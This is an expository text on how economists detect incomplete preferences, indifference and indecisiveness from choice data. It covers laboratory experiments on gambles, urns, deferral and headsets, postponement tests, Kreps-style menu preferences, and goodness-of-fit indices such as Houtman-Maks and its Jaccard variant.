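Suppose the flat hunter is observed over many choices from each pair, and produces one of these two records.

| Pair | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| x and y | 50% each | 50% each |
| x+ and y | 50% each | 50% each |
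| x+ and x | x+ 100% | x+ 95%, x 5% |

In record A, x+ always beats x but doesn't always beat y, so the agent is indecisive between x and y. Ok and Tserenjigmid use an example with the same structure and point out that a complete ranking can't produce it. Such a ranking would have to tie y with both x and x+ while placing x+ strictly above x, which violates transitivity.

Record B differs only in that she took the darker version of the quiet flat one time in twenty. That is enough to remove the evidence that she can't compare y with the others. She now sometimes chooses each option from every pair, and if she also sometimes chooses each from the menu of three, the rules give a three-way tie. The more natural explanation is that she can't compare y with the others and occasionally chooses x over x+ by mistake, but the method doesn't allow for mistakes.

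Ok and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that even an agent who chooses x over y 99 per cent of the time can pass their test for indifference. They therefore regard passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for explaining the agent's choices by indifference.

Ok and Tserenjigmid consider a third motive, experimentation. A diner with a favourite dish may occasionally order something else to try it, and may try the dishes she ranks lower less often. If this is why her choices vary, how often she chooses each dish matters. In most of the standard models they examine, she likes x at least as much as y if and only if she chooses x at least half the time, so choosing x 99 per cent of the time indicates that she strictly prefers it. An observer could therefore infer either a tie or a strict preference from the same record, depending on why the observer thinks her choices vary.

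### Letting people answer "I don't know"

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) reports an experiment that let subjects say they couldn't rank two options, which most experiments don't allow. The main sample was 639 people recruited online, who compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $14 if the word wasn't a verb and $2 if it was. In each of 50 comparisons, subjects could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say that they didn't know how they ranked them.

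Paying people with the gamble they choose doesn't work when the answer is "I don't know". If the experimenter then picks at random, giving that answer amounts to choosing a coin toss between the gambles. Nielsen and Rigotti instead told subjects that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers, ignoring any comparison they said they couldn't make, and then choose between two new gambles for them. This gave subjects a reason to report a clear preference if they had one, and otherwise to keep an arbitrary answer out of the calculation.

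At least once, 39 per cent of subjects said that they didn't know. They did so rarely, in about 3 per cent of all comparisons, and reported ties in between 4 and 5 per cent. Several checks suggest that they understood the difference between the two answers:

- When Nielsen and Rigotti offered a gamble against itself, 93 per cent called it a tie and fewer than 1 per cent said that they didn't know.
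- A separate group compared gambles with some of the payments hidden or written as long sums. In the two most complicated comparisons about half said they didn't know, and 76 per cent said so at least once.
- Gambles that subjects called tied tended to have similar payments, while those they couldn't rank were further apart.

The last result fits the case of the flat hunter, who finds it hard to choose because the flats are good in different ways. It counts against the idea that "I don't know" just meant a near tie.

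A further check does little to distinguish indifference from inability to compare, because the same prediction holds for both. If a subject either is indifferent between a gamble and the standard one or can't rank them, she shouldn't prefer the standard gamble to anything that pays more than the first gamble in every case. When subjects had a strict preference in such comparisons, 87 per cent preferred the better gamble if the original pair was unranked, and 89 per cent did if it was tied. To use small improvements to separate the two, one would have to know how often subjects still couldn't rank the better gamble against the standard one.

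Nielsen and Rigotti also asked why people couldn't rank the gambles. Truman Bewley's theory is that people have no single estimate of the chance of a verb, and prefer one gamble to another only if it is better at every probability they consider possible. Among subjects who were unsure of their estimate, 43 per cent reported incompleteness, but so did 36 per cent of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new subjects the exact odds, 37 per cent reported it, almost the same as before. They conclude that most of the incompleteness came from people's tastes, such as how much risk they were willing to take.

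Ties give another reason to doubt that beliefs were the full explanation. Gerasimou's *On the indifference relation in Bewley preferences* shows that with two possible outcomes, a person in Bewley's model who has any gaps has no ties between different gambles. A tie would require equal expected utility at every probability in her range, but two different gambles on a verb can have equal expected utility at one probability at most. So a subject who truthfully reports both ties and gaps doesn't fit the model. Such people seem to exist outside this experiment too. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, the subjects whom models of incomplete preferences explained best typically had both ties and gaps.

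The same subjects also answered all 50 questions in a version that forced them to choose one gamble. In this forced version, they reversed 14 per cent of the strict preferences they had reported in the free version. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals may reveal gaps in people's preferences that they aren't aware of. On that reading, 95 per cent of subjects revealed incompleteness indirectly, and 98 per cent revealed it directly or indirectly.

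The 98 per cent figure is weak evidence. Each subject reported about 44 strict preferences on average. If each preference had an independent 14 per cent chance of being reversed, for whatever reason, more than 99 per cent of subjects would reverse at least one. Even with a 5 per cent chance of reversal through carelessness, about 90 per cent would do so. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't use their data to distinguish hidden gaps from random variation in choice.

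The pattern across questions is better evidence that subjects reversed their choices because they couldn't compare the options. The comparisons that many subjects reversed were the ones that other subjects most often said they couldn't make, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83 for the two standard gambles. This shows that some comparisons are harder than others. But people also make more mistakes on hard questions, so it doesn't show that each reversal came from an inability to compare.

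Forcing people to choose made them less consistent. Choices violated transitivity 4.0 per cent of the time in the forced version, compared with 1.7 per cent for strict preferences in the free version, or 3.3 per cent with reported ties included. In the forced version, 29 per cent of violations involved a pair that the subject had called tied or unrankable when she was free to say so, which is only modestly higher than the 22 per cent for transitive choices.

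### Improving an urn in small steps

Cettolin and Riedl (2015) looked for incomplete preferences without asking subjects about them. Their design is close to a small-improvement test repeated twenty times. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* is the working paper behind the 2019 study that found incomplete preferences in about half of its subjects.

Each subject first picked a winning colour, red or black. She then made 21 choices between drawing a ball from urn A and drawing one from urn B. A ball of her colour paid €15. Each urn held 100 balls. She knew the mix in urn A, which went from all red to all black, changing by five balls with each choice. She didn't know the mix in urn B, which stayed the same throughout. She could also select "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would choose for her.

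If urn B is worth a definite amount to her, at most one version of urn A can be exactly as good, because every added winning ball makes urn A better. She should therefore select the middle answer no more than once. If she instead thinks her chance of winning with urn B is somewhere between 33 and 47 per cent, she can't rank it against versions of urn A with a 35, 40 or 45 per cent chance, and may select the middle answer for all three.

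Cettolin and Riedl analysed 35 of their 55 subjects, excluding those who made a plainly inferior choice at either end of the list. Of the 35, 48 per cent gave the middle answer at least twice, most of them in consecutive questions. These subjects had declared themselves indifferent between urn B and several urns that were obviously not equally good, so at most one of those declarations can have been a true tie.

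Two further experiments tested other explanations and a prediction:

- Mistakes or a failure to notice small differences should affect other choices too. Cettolin and Riedl replaced urn B with a certain €7.50, and 90 per cent of subjects then gave the middle answer at most once. Regret at having chosen the wrong option, another possible motive for leaving the choice to chance, should also have shown up here.
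- If the prize for urn B rises to €20, the range of unrankable versions of urn A should move upwards. For the subject with the 33 to 47 per cent range, it becomes 45 to 60 per cent if she values gambles at their average payout. Middle answers did become significantly more common at 55 and 60 per cent. Cettolin and Riedl also expected more middle answers overall, but the rise from 2.1 to 2.6 per subject wasn't statistically significant.

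Another possible explanation for repeating the middle answer is that people treat different probabilities as nearly the same. Estimates based on each subject's choices among ordinary lotteries indicate that only 3 of the 17 subjects who repeated the middle answer did this strongly enough to explain those answers.

The comparison with €7.50 is the most important of these checks, but it has a weakness. A half chance of €15 has an average payout of exactly €7.50, so many subjects could find the crossing point by simple arithmetic, which they couldn't do for urn B. A subject might have had a definite value for urn B but known it poorly, and given the middle answer whenever she was unsure whether urn A was above or below that value. Chang's coffee and tea example has the same difficulty, because a person who can't find her ranking behaves much like one who doesn't have one.

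Some subjects may also have wanted the random draw for its own sake. According to Nielsen and Rigotti, Cettolin and Riedl had concluded by the 2019 version of their paper that some of the randomising came from incompleteness and the rest from a preference for randomising.

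## Letting the agent postpone the choice

So far the flat hunter has had to choose between the quiet flat and the bright one straight away. Suppose the landlords offer to hold both flats until Friday for £5. If she likes the flats equally, she has no reason to pay, because she would be just as happy taking either one now. If she can't yet compare them, she may well pay for a few more days to think.

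Danan turned this difference into a test in a 2003 paper, *A Behavioral Model of Individual Welfare*. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, calls the assumption behind it "reflecting-then-acting". Other economists know it as learning-then-acting. Write {x} for committing to x now, and {x, y} for keeping both options open. The assumption is then:

x and y are incomparable if and only if {x, y} ≻ {x} and {x, y} ≻ {y}.

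Economists call a strict preference for keeping several options open a preference for flexibility.

### Why waiting has to cost something

An agent who likes x and y equally loses nothing by postponing the choice, so she may postpone it. An agent who strictly prefers x may postpone too, since she can still take x later. When neither agent loses anything by waiting, the observer learns nothing from seeing one wait. Danan therefore adds a small gain, ε, to each option if the agent commits to it now.

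- If she likes x and y equally, she commits, because x + ε is better than anything she could get by waiting.
- If she strictly likes x more, she commits to x + ε for the same reason.
- If she can't compare x and y, then by Danan's assumption she strictly prefers to wait, and she still waits if ε is small enough.

Given the assumption, an observer needs to ask the agent only two questions to prove a gap in her ranking. The gap is proved if she would rather wait than have x + ε and would also rather wait than have y + ε. If she commits instead, he can't conclude that she ranks x and y, because the gain of ε may have been worth more to her than waiting.

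Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, use an assumption of the same form and consider its two directions separately. They find it uncontroversial that someone who would rather postpone than take either x or y can't compare them. If she preferred x to y, they argue, it would be contradictory to want to keep y available. They regard the converse, that someone who can't compare two options would rather postpone, as a real psychological claim, because some people dislike leaving things undecided.

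The supposedly uncontroversial direction also has exceptions, because an agent can postpone a choice even when she has a definite preference. A walker packing for tomorrow has room for either a sun hat or a coat. The forecast is good, so she would take the hat if she had to pack tonight. She would still rather pack in the morning, when she can look out of the window, because she wants to keep the coat available in case it rains.

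### What an open menu is worth

David Kreps gave the standard account of why people value flexibility in a 1979 paper. In his model, an agent doesn't know what her tastes will be when she finally chooses from a menu. For each taste she might have, she takes the value of the option she would then choose, and she adds these values up:

V(A) = Σₛ maxₓ∈A uₛ(x)

Here A is a menu, s is a possible future taste, and uₛ(x) is the value of option x under that taste. These values are already weighted by the probability of each taste.

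Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to have either of two tastes tomorrow. Under one, x is worth 4 to her and y is worth nothing. Under the other, the values are reversed.

| | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to x | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Commit to y | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Keep both open | 4 | 4 | 4 |

She would pay up to 2 to wait.

Even an observer who knew how she values every menu couldn't work out how likely each taste is. Suppose instead that taste 1 has a probability of a quarter and makes x worth 8, while taste 2 has a probability of three quarters and makes y worth 8/3. Each option alone is still worth 2, and the open menu is still worth 4. A likely taste that matters little to her has the same effect on these values as an unlikely one that matters a lot. To tell these cases apart, the observer would have to assume that something, such as a dollar, is worth the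 same to her under both tastes.

An agent's choices among Kreps's menus don't reveal which tastes she thinks possible either. Nina and Rosa each expect to have one of three tastes tomorrow, and the numbers are how much each drink would add to a menu's value.

| | Nina | Rosa |
|---|---|---|
| Tea taste | tea 2, coffee 1, juice 0 | tea 2, juice 1, coffee 0 |
| Coffee taste | coffee 2, juice 1, tea 0 | coffee 2, tea 1, juice 0 |
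| Juice taste | juice 2, tea 1, coffee 0 | juice 2, coffee 1, tea 0 |

Nina's and Rosa's columns have no rankings in common, but both women value any single drink at 3, any two drinks at 5 and all three at 6. They therefore rank every menu the same way.

In a 2001 paper, Eddie Dekel, Bart Lipman and Aldo Rustichini solved this part of the problem by putting lotteries on the menus. Suppose the café offers tea, coffee and a ticket that gives a 60 per cent chance of tea and a 40 per cent chance of juice. Under the tea and coffee tastes, both women have their favourite drink on the menu and ignore the ticket. Under the juice taste, Nina would choose the ticket over tea, because tea is worth 1 to her and the ticket is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. Rosa would choose coffee over the ticket, because coffee is worth 1 to her and the ticket is worth only 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. Nina will therefore pay a little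 to have the ticket on the menu, and Rosa won't.

With enough menus of this kind, an observer can uniquely identify the set of possible tastes, provided that the agent values lotteries by their average utility under each taste. The observer still can't separate the probability of a taste from its intensity.

### A missing ranking or an uncertain taste?

In the earlier example, x and y are each worth 2 to the woman. If she has to choose today and picks x, a bonus of 0.1 on y, or any smaller bonus, will reverse her choice because y is then worth more than x. By the small-bonus test, she is therefore indifferent. But she would also pay up to 2 to wait, so by Danan's assumption she can't compare x and y.

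Like the walker with the hat, she could want to postpone even if she had a strict preference today. If x were worth 5 under taste 1, it would be worth 2.5 today and y would still be worth 2. She would choose x today, even if y came with a bonus of 0.1. The open menu would be worth 4.5, so she would still pay up to 2 to wait.

Which test is right depends on what it means to like x at least as much as y while one's tastes are uncertain. Kreps's formula implies that

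V({x, y}) − V({x}) = Σₛ max(0, uₛ(y) − uₛ(x))

The sum is positive exactly when y is better than x under at least one taste. So she strictly prefers waiting to committing to either option exactly when x is better under at least one taste and y is better under at least one other.

If "she likes x at least as much as y" means that x is at least as good under every taste she might have, then her preference has a gap whenever her possible tastes disagree, and Danan's assumption follows from Kreps's formula. If it means that x is at least as good on average, she has a complete ranking today and the assumption is false. Danan favours something close to the stricter meaning, since he links his assumption to the traditional interpretation of preference for flexibility as uncertainty about tastes.

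This choice of meaning affects which behavior looks rational. Manzini and Mariotti propose a "sure thing" principle, under which an agent who prefers a to b and c to d should prefer keeping a and c open to keeping b and d open. Among other things, this rules out cycles of strict preference. If she preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, the first two preferences would give {a, b} ≻ {b, c}. Combining this with her preference for c over a would give {a, b, c} ≻ {a, b, c}, which is impossible.

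But the woman with uncertain tastes can reasonably violate the principle. Suppose a is worth 2.5 and c is worth 2.6, whichever taste she turns out to have. She prefers a to x and c to y, because x and y are each worth only 2 on average. But keeping x and y open is worth 4 to her, compared with 2.6 for keeping a and c open. Manzini and Mariotti defend the principle by arguing that, whichever option is eventually chosen from the worse menu, the better menu offers something strictly better. That is true only if she will still prefer a to x when she finally chooses.

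An observer can get further by combining the postponement test with a bonus on whichever option she rejects in a forced choice.

| The agent | Small bonus on the rejected option | Pays to wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Likes x and y equally and expects no change | She switches | No |
| Strictly likes one more and expects no change | She doesn't switch | No |
| Ranks x and y by their average over uncertain tastes | She switches if the averages are equal | Yes |
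| Can't rank them but expects to be able to later | She may not switch | Yes |
| Can't rank them and expects never to | She may not switch | No |

If she pays to wait and also switches for every bonus he tries, however small and whichever option he adds it to, the natural explanation is that she is averaging over uncertain tastes. If she pays to wait but doesn't switch, he should try larger bonuses. These also let him distinguish the flat hunter from a woman who just doesn't notice small differences. Someone who values x at 2.5 and y at 2 will switch to y as soon as its bonus passes 0.5, but someone who can't compare the two may have no exact point at which she switches.

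### Lotteries and sure gains

Danan and the economist Anthony Ziegelmeyer used the postponement test in the laboratory. They recruited subjects for two sessions a week apart, so that each subject could choose in the first session or postpone the choice until the second. To keep the questions simple, every choice was between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes.

Suppose the lottery pays €10 or €20, the sure gain is €14, and committing now adds 10 cents. A subject then chooses between

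- the open choice and the lottery with prizes of €10.10 or €20.10
- the open choice and a sure €14.10.

If she took the open choice both times, Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that she couldn't compare the lottery with €14. A week later the experimenters drew one of her decisions at random. She got the option she had committed to or, if she had kept both open, chose between them then. Since the reward came in the second session either way, impatience gave her no reason to commit.

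In *Are preferences incomplete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2004) constructed a measure of incompleteness from such choices. Two thirds of the subjects whose choices fitted the theory had a measure above zero. The average was about 17 per cent, significantly more than 10 per cent. They found no significant relationship between how risky a lottery was and how easily subjects could compare it with a sure gain, which counts against the simple explanation that people waited because risk made them nervous.

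In a longer version two years later, *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) again found that preferences were significantly incomplete. Even after allowing for this incompleteness, they found that subjects were still risk-averse overall. This suggests that economists can use forced choices to measure attitudes to risk without gaps in people's preferences seriously distorting the results.

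The small gain for committing deals well with indifference, but not with a subject who has a complete ranking today and is uncertain about her future tastes. She might value the lottery at exactly €14.30 on average and still pay 10 cents to wait, even though its odds won't change, because by next week she may have an unexpected bill and want the sure money.

Cettolin and Riedl make a more general form of this objection. They point out that Danan and Ziegelmeyer's claim to have found "true indecisiveness" requires assuming a link between incomplete preferences and preference for flexibility. Danan states this assumption openly, so it is a limit on what the experiment can prove rather than a mistake in it. The 17 per cent measures how much subjects valued the chance to decide later and, if the link holds, it also measures gaps in their preferences.

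### Gerasimou's model of deferral

The postponement test needs special menus and bonuses. It would be simpler to give the agent an ordinary menu, let her say "not now", and infer the gaps in her preferences from when she says it, but this requires a theory of when people defer.

*Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral* (Gerasimou, 2016) proposes a rule under which an agent takes an option only if she likes it at least as much as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. Gerasimou later used this rule as one of his models of the gift-card choices. Under this rule, the flat hunter would behave as follows, where x+ is the quiet flat with the larger window.

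| Menu | What she does |
|---|---|
| x, y | Defers |
| x, x+ | Takes x+ |
| x+, y | Defers |
| x, x+, y | Defers |

An observer who has seen her respond to every menu can then classify each pair of options.

- She is indifferent between two options if, whenever both are available and she would choose one, she would also choose the other.
- She can't compare them if she never chooses either when the other is available.
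- She strictly prefers one if she chooses it from some menu and rejects the other.

Eliaz and Ok could identify a gap only when a third option, such as x+, beat one of the two but not the other. Gerasimou doesn't need a third option, because the flat hunter defers when offered x and y, while an indifferent woman would accept either. The flat hunter's choices also satisfy the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, which they violate under Eliaz and Ok's rule. This test is simpler, but the observer has to trust Gerasimou's rule. If the flat hunter sometimes takes a flat that merely isn't worse than the others, as Eliaz and Ok assume, the observer will mistake her arbitrary pick for a preference.

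People also defer when they dislike everything on offer or find the menu too complicated. Gerasimou models each reason separately, and in both models the agent has a complete ranking. In the first, she defers unless her favourite option is good enough. In the second, large menus can overwhelm her, so she defers when a menu is too complex and otherwise picks her favourite.

An observer can tell these reasons apart by changing the menu. He can offer the options one at a time to find out whether she dislikes them. The flat hunter will take the quiet flat if it is the only one, which shows that she finds it acceptable. He can add an option that is better than all the others to find out whether she is overwhelmed. She will take the new option if she deferred because she couldn't compare the original ones, but she will go on deferring if there were too many, since there is now one more.

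Gerasimou also gives a two-period version of the model, in which the agent keeps every ranking she had at the start and fills in the gaps before her second choice. She can fill them in any way that produces a transitive ranking. So if the flat hunter takes the quiet flat on Friday, the observer can't infer that she preferred it on Monday.

### Putting off the choice of a headset

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on deferral, one run in 2013–14 and the other in 2018, using five headsets similar in price but different in features. Subjects saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets. One group had to choose a headset from every menu, and the other could answer "I'm not choosing now".

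As in Gerasimou's gift-card experiment, each subject chose at the end from one randomly drawn menu, and could lose some cash if she had earlier deferred on that menu or now changed her choice. Only one subject in four won a headset, and only those winners could lose cash.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting cash | £7 | £8 |
| Cost of having deferred | £1 | £0.50 |
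| Cost of changing one's choice | £4 | £6 |
| Could try the headsets before the final choice | Yes | No |

About a third of the subjects who were free to defer did so at least once, and they deferred on nearly half of the menus. Subjects deferred about as often in the second experiment, where waiting brought no new information, as in the first. They weren't noticeably more likely to defer on larger menus or on earlier ones. Curiosity about the headsets and confusion over long menus are therefore less likely to be the main reasons for deferring. The comparison between the experiments is rough, though, because deferring was also cheaper in the second.

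Because changing one's choice costs money, a subject with a complete ranking may still defer in case her ranking changes. Suppose a subject in the second experiment ranks two headsets today but thinks that she may rank them differently by the end of the session. If she would then value the other headset by at least £6 more, committing now costs her £6 if she changes her mind, while deferring costs her 50 pence either way. She should defer if the chance of changing her mind is more than one in twelve. In the first experiment, it would have to be more than one in four.

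### Did deferral reveal missing rankings?

If people defer because they can't compare some headsets, then forcing them to choose should produce inconsistent choices. In line with this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that 57 per cent of the subjects who had to choose every time satisfied the Weak Axiom, compared with 71 per cent of those who could defer.

Part of that difference is automatic, because someone who defers a lot makes fewer choices that could conflict. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would have passed the test on the same menus, which shrank the gap from 14 percentage points to 4. A further experiment with lotteries instead of headsets found no significant overall difference in consistency between people who could defer and people who couldn't.

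A personality questionnaire provides stronger evidence. Subjects rated 22 statements about how they make decisions, such as "It is hard for me to come to a decision". Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared the third of subjects who scored lowest on indecisiveness with the third who scored highest.

| Subjects who satisfied the Weak Axiom | Decisive | Indecisive |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 70% | 47% |
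| Could defer | 72% | 78% |

Being free to defer made a large difference to indecisive people but almost none to decisive ones. If the gap between the groups came only from making fewer choices, some of it should also appear among any decisive people who deferred. The pattern fits the idea that indecisive people choose arbitrarily when forced to choose, and defer on the hard menus when they can.

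Subjects who deferred also scored higher on indecisiveness than those who never did (0.435 against 0.360 on a scale from 0 to 1). This difference is less informative than it looks, because the questionnaire included statements like "I delay deciding" and so partly measured people's tendency to defer.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues then compared Gerasimou's deferral rule with ordinary utility maximisation. The deferral rule fitted 81 per cent of the subjects who deferred at least once better than utility maximisation did. The comparison favoured the deferral rule, since an ordinary utility maximiser never defers and every deferral counts against that model. On a stricter test, the deferral rule fitted every choice and deferral made by 30 per cent of these subjects.

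One of these subjects faced menus drawn from five headsets, v, w, x, y and z. She chose v from v, w and y, and z from z, w and y, so she preferred both v and z to w and y. She deferred when offered only v and z, and again when offered v, w, y and z, as she should if the only two contenders are a pair she can't compare. From these responses, the observer recovers a partial ranking with v and z at the top, neither ranked above the other, without having to guess which of them she would have taken.

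Still, the rule failed to fit most deferring subjects perfectly, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can identify incomplete preferences from deferral alone.

### When postponing is a habit

In the first experiment, some menus contained a single headset. A subject gained nothing by deferring on these, since she would still have to take the headset and would pay £1 for the delay. Yet 58 subjects, about two in five of those who were free to defer and had understood the instructions, did so at least once. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these subjects from the main analysis, and report that including them makes the main results statistically stronger.

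These people had some reason for postponing other than failing to compare two options. Some may have disliked the headset they were offered or hoped for something better, and some may have liked pressing the button that postponed the choice. An observer who relies on postponement should therefore include a few questions with an obvious answer. If the flat hunter pays to postpone the choice between the quiet flat and the same flat with a larger window, the observer shouldn't read much into her paying to postpone the choice between the quiet flat and the bright one. The second headset experiment had no menus with only one option, so we can't tell how many of its subjects would have failed this check.

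Habit can also mislead the observer in the other direction. A man who prides himself on quick decisions may immediately choose one of two jobs he can't compare, and so appear to clearly prefer it.

### People who would pay not to have the choice

Some people who can't compare two options would rather not have to choose between them. Manzini and Mariotti imagine a Mr Q who is taking a woman to a film and then to dinner on their first date. He can't decide between a cheap bar, which might make him look stingy, and an expensive restaurant, which might look as if he were trying too hard. One cinema is next to a bar, another is next to a restaurant, and a third is next to a place that has both. The third cinema would let him postpone the decision, but he would worry about it all through the film, so he prefers either of the other two.

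In *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020) build a theory for people like Mr Q. They argue that waiting is useful only if the agent expects to be able to compare the options later. If she knows that she never will, postponing the choice only prolongs her discomfort. Their most extreme example comes from the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz has to choose which of her two children will die. She would surely prefer not to have the choice, and more time would not help her.

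Arlegi and colleagues distinguish two forms of this aversion. In the intrinsic form, any pair of options the agent can't compare makes a menu worse. In the instrumental form, such a pair makes the menu worse only if the agent might choose from it. For example, a vegetarian with the instrumental form who can't compare chicken with turkey isn't bothered when a restaurant adds turkey to a menu of chicken and a vegetable dish, because she will order the vegetable dish. She would be bothered if the restaurant added a second vegetable dish that she couldn't compare with the first.

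For someone with either form of aversion, two incomparable options on their own give the reverse of Danan's pattern:

{x} ≻ {x, y} and {y} ≻ {x, y}

This is a problem for the postponement test as it stands, since Mr Q will commit at once and seem to have a ranking. But the reversed pattern is also informative. People avoid larger menus for other reasons, such as temptation. A dieter may prefer a menu of salad to a menu of salad and cake, but she won't prefer a menu of only cake to a menu of both, because the salad does her no harm. So if somebody would pay to have either option alone rather than a menu of both, incomparability is a better explanation than temptation.

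So an observer can look for gaps by asking whether the agent would pay to keep the choice open and whether she would pay to close it. He will still miss people for whom the two motives cancel out. Someone who values the extra time at £3, but would also pay £3 to be spared the worry, will pay for neither.

Danan later studied this aversion with Ani Guerdjikova and Alexander Zimper. Their *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* (2012) models an agent who dislikes being indecisive and may still be unsure of her preferences when she has to choose. It therefore describes people who, unlike those in Danan's 2003 assumption, don't expect waiting to settle their preferences. According to Arlegi and colleagues, the paper's rule for ranking menus can be restated as a special case of the instrumental form.

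Many people seem to follow Danan's assumption on some menus and avoid temptation on others. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, found that this behavior is harder to model than one would expect. They consider an agent who has gaps in her preferences and follows a cautious rule of leaving her options open when in doubt. They also make two technical assumptions that are common in theories of choice between menus, continuity and independence. Independence requires that mixing two menus with the same third menu in the same proportions never changes how she ranks them.

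Under these conditions, an agent who is unsure about even one pair of menus must value flexibility everywhere, so she can never strictly prefer a menu of salad to a menu of salad and cake. The model therefore can't explain someone who pays to postpone one decision and pays to keep cake off the menu for another. She may be breaking the cautious rule, in which case her postponing isn't good evidence of a gap in her preferences, or she may be violating independence, in which case it still could be. A different model, from Arlegi and colleagues, allows both behaviors. Its agent expects to resolve some of her gaps but not others, so she pays to keep a choice open where she expects to make up her mind and avoids keeping it open where she doesn't.

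## Fitting one ranking to noisy choices

An agent has chosen once from every pair among five options. Nine of her ten choices follow the order a, b, c, d, e, but she took e over a.

If she never takes an option she likes less, she must like all five options equally, because her choices form a cycle through them. But she may have pressed the wrong button when she took e over a. Weak consistency then fails for that one choice, and the other nine suggest that she strictly prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, and d to e. The same ten choices therefore give a ranking with no ties if the observer allows for a single mistake, and a tie among all five options otherwise.

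Even if he does, the other nine choices contain no cycle, so each of the four neighbouring pairs may be tied or strict, and 2⁴ = 16 rankings fit, including the fully strict one.

### Asking again

The easiest way to get new evidence is to offer e and a again. Suppose the agent makes a mistake one time in ten when she has a strict preference, and chooses either option with equal probability when she has none. Five more offers would then go as follows.

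| She takes a | Chance if she prefers a | Chance if she likes them equally |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 59% | 3% |
| 4 times | 33% | 16% |
| 3 times | 7% | 31% |
| 2 times or fewer | 1% | 50% |

If she chooses *a* all five times, the result is about 19 times as likely under the first reading as under the second. If she chooses *e* all five times, slips are an implausible explanation, because five in a row would happen only once in 100,000 tries. She might instead be breaking a tie by habit, be unable to compare *e* with *a*, or have cyclic preferences.

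Small bonuses help with these cases. We assume the bonus is one cent, which matters less to her than any of her strict preferences.

| Offer | Strict ranking, one slip | Five-way tie |
|---|---|---|
| a, or e with a cent | a | e with a cent |
| e, or a with a cent | a with a cent | a with a cent |
| a, or b with a cent | a | b with a cent |

The second offer can show that both readings are wrong, if she keeps taking e even when a comes with a cent, but it can't show which one is right. The observer can also find out which of the 16 rankings is hers by testing the four neighbouring pairs, with the cent on the later option each time. She may make mistakes on these questions too, so he should ask each one more than once. If she makes a mistake one time in ten, the majority of three answers is wrong about 3 per cent of the time.

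### Counting the choices that don't fit

Often the observer can't ask again and has to make do with the record he has. In 1985 Houtman and Maks proposed judging such a record by the fewest observations one would have to remove to make the rest consistent. For an agent who picks one option from each menu, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* defines the measure as

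HM = the minimum, over all strict rankings ≻, of the number of menus A with C(A) ≠ C≻(A)

where C(A) is what she chose from menu A and C≻(A) is the best option on it according to the ranking. Some economists count what is left instead of what they remove. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes the index as the largest number of observations consistent with rational choice, which is nine here.

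The agent's HM score is 1. Her choices contain three cycles of three options (a, b, e; a, c, e; and a, d, e), and her choice of e over a is the only one whose removal breaks all three.

With five options, an agent can easily get only one misfit in ten by chance. There are 1,024 ways to choose from the ten pairs, of which 120 follow a strict ranking perfectly and another 480 are one choice away from doing so. An agent who tossed a coin for every pair would therefore have at most one misfit about 59 per cent of the time. Close fits are less likely to occur by chance in larger experiments. In Gerasimou's experiment with 50 menus of gift cards, about half of the people who had to choose came within 10 per cent of a perfect fit, compared with practically none of his simulated random choosers.

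The HM score also doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. Choosing e, the bottom option, over a, the top one, counts the same as choosing c over b. Other indices do measure the size of mistakes, for instance by how much money a trader could extract from someone with inconsistent choices. However, *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) proves that several well-known indices can't be both accurate and continuous for consumer data. The HM index is accurate, meaning it gives a perfect score only to data that some well-behaved utility function explains, but it isn't continuous, so a tiny change in the data can make it jump.

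Computing it can also be slow. A computer can quickly check all 120 strict rankings of five options, but ten options have over 3.6 million. For purchase data, *A Polynomial-Time Test for Peak-Oriented Rationalizability* (2026) describes the corresponding decision problem as NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large data set.

### Why ties always fit

Suppose the observer now allows ties in the ranking and counts either choice between tied options as correct. The best fit is then perfect for every possible record, because a ranking that ties all the options fits any choices.

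One remedy is to make a tie predict something. Gerasimou's subjects could select several options, so a tie at the top of a menu predicts that they select all the tied options. He then measures how far each answer is from the prediction with the Jaccard distance, a standard way of comparing two sets:

J = 1 − (number of options in both sets) / (number of options in either set)

The Jaccard-Houtman-Maks score adds up these distances over all menus and takes the lowest total that any ranking can achieve. For example, if the ranking is a ∼ b ≻ c ≻ d and the menu is a, b and c, the predicted choice is both a and b.

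| She selects | Distance |
|---|---|
| a and b | 0 |
| a | 1/2 |
| b and c | 2/3 |
| c | 1 |

Gerasimou's text gives b and c a distance of 1, which seems to be an error, since b is in both sets. The plain HM rule would give each of the last three answers a score of 1. When the agent picks a single option and the ranking is strict, the two scores are the same.

Now suppose the agent with five options was free to select both options in each pair and still selected only one.

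| Ranking | Mistakes if a tie allows either pick | Jaccard total |
|---|---|---|
| a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e | 1 | 1 |
| a ∼ b ≻ c ≻ d ∼ e | 1 | 2 |
| a ∼ b ∼ c ∼ d ∼ e | 0 | 5 |

The strict ranking has a much better Jaccard total. But the Jaccard rule also gives a half-point penalty when an indifferent agent names only tea, although weak consistency allows that choice.

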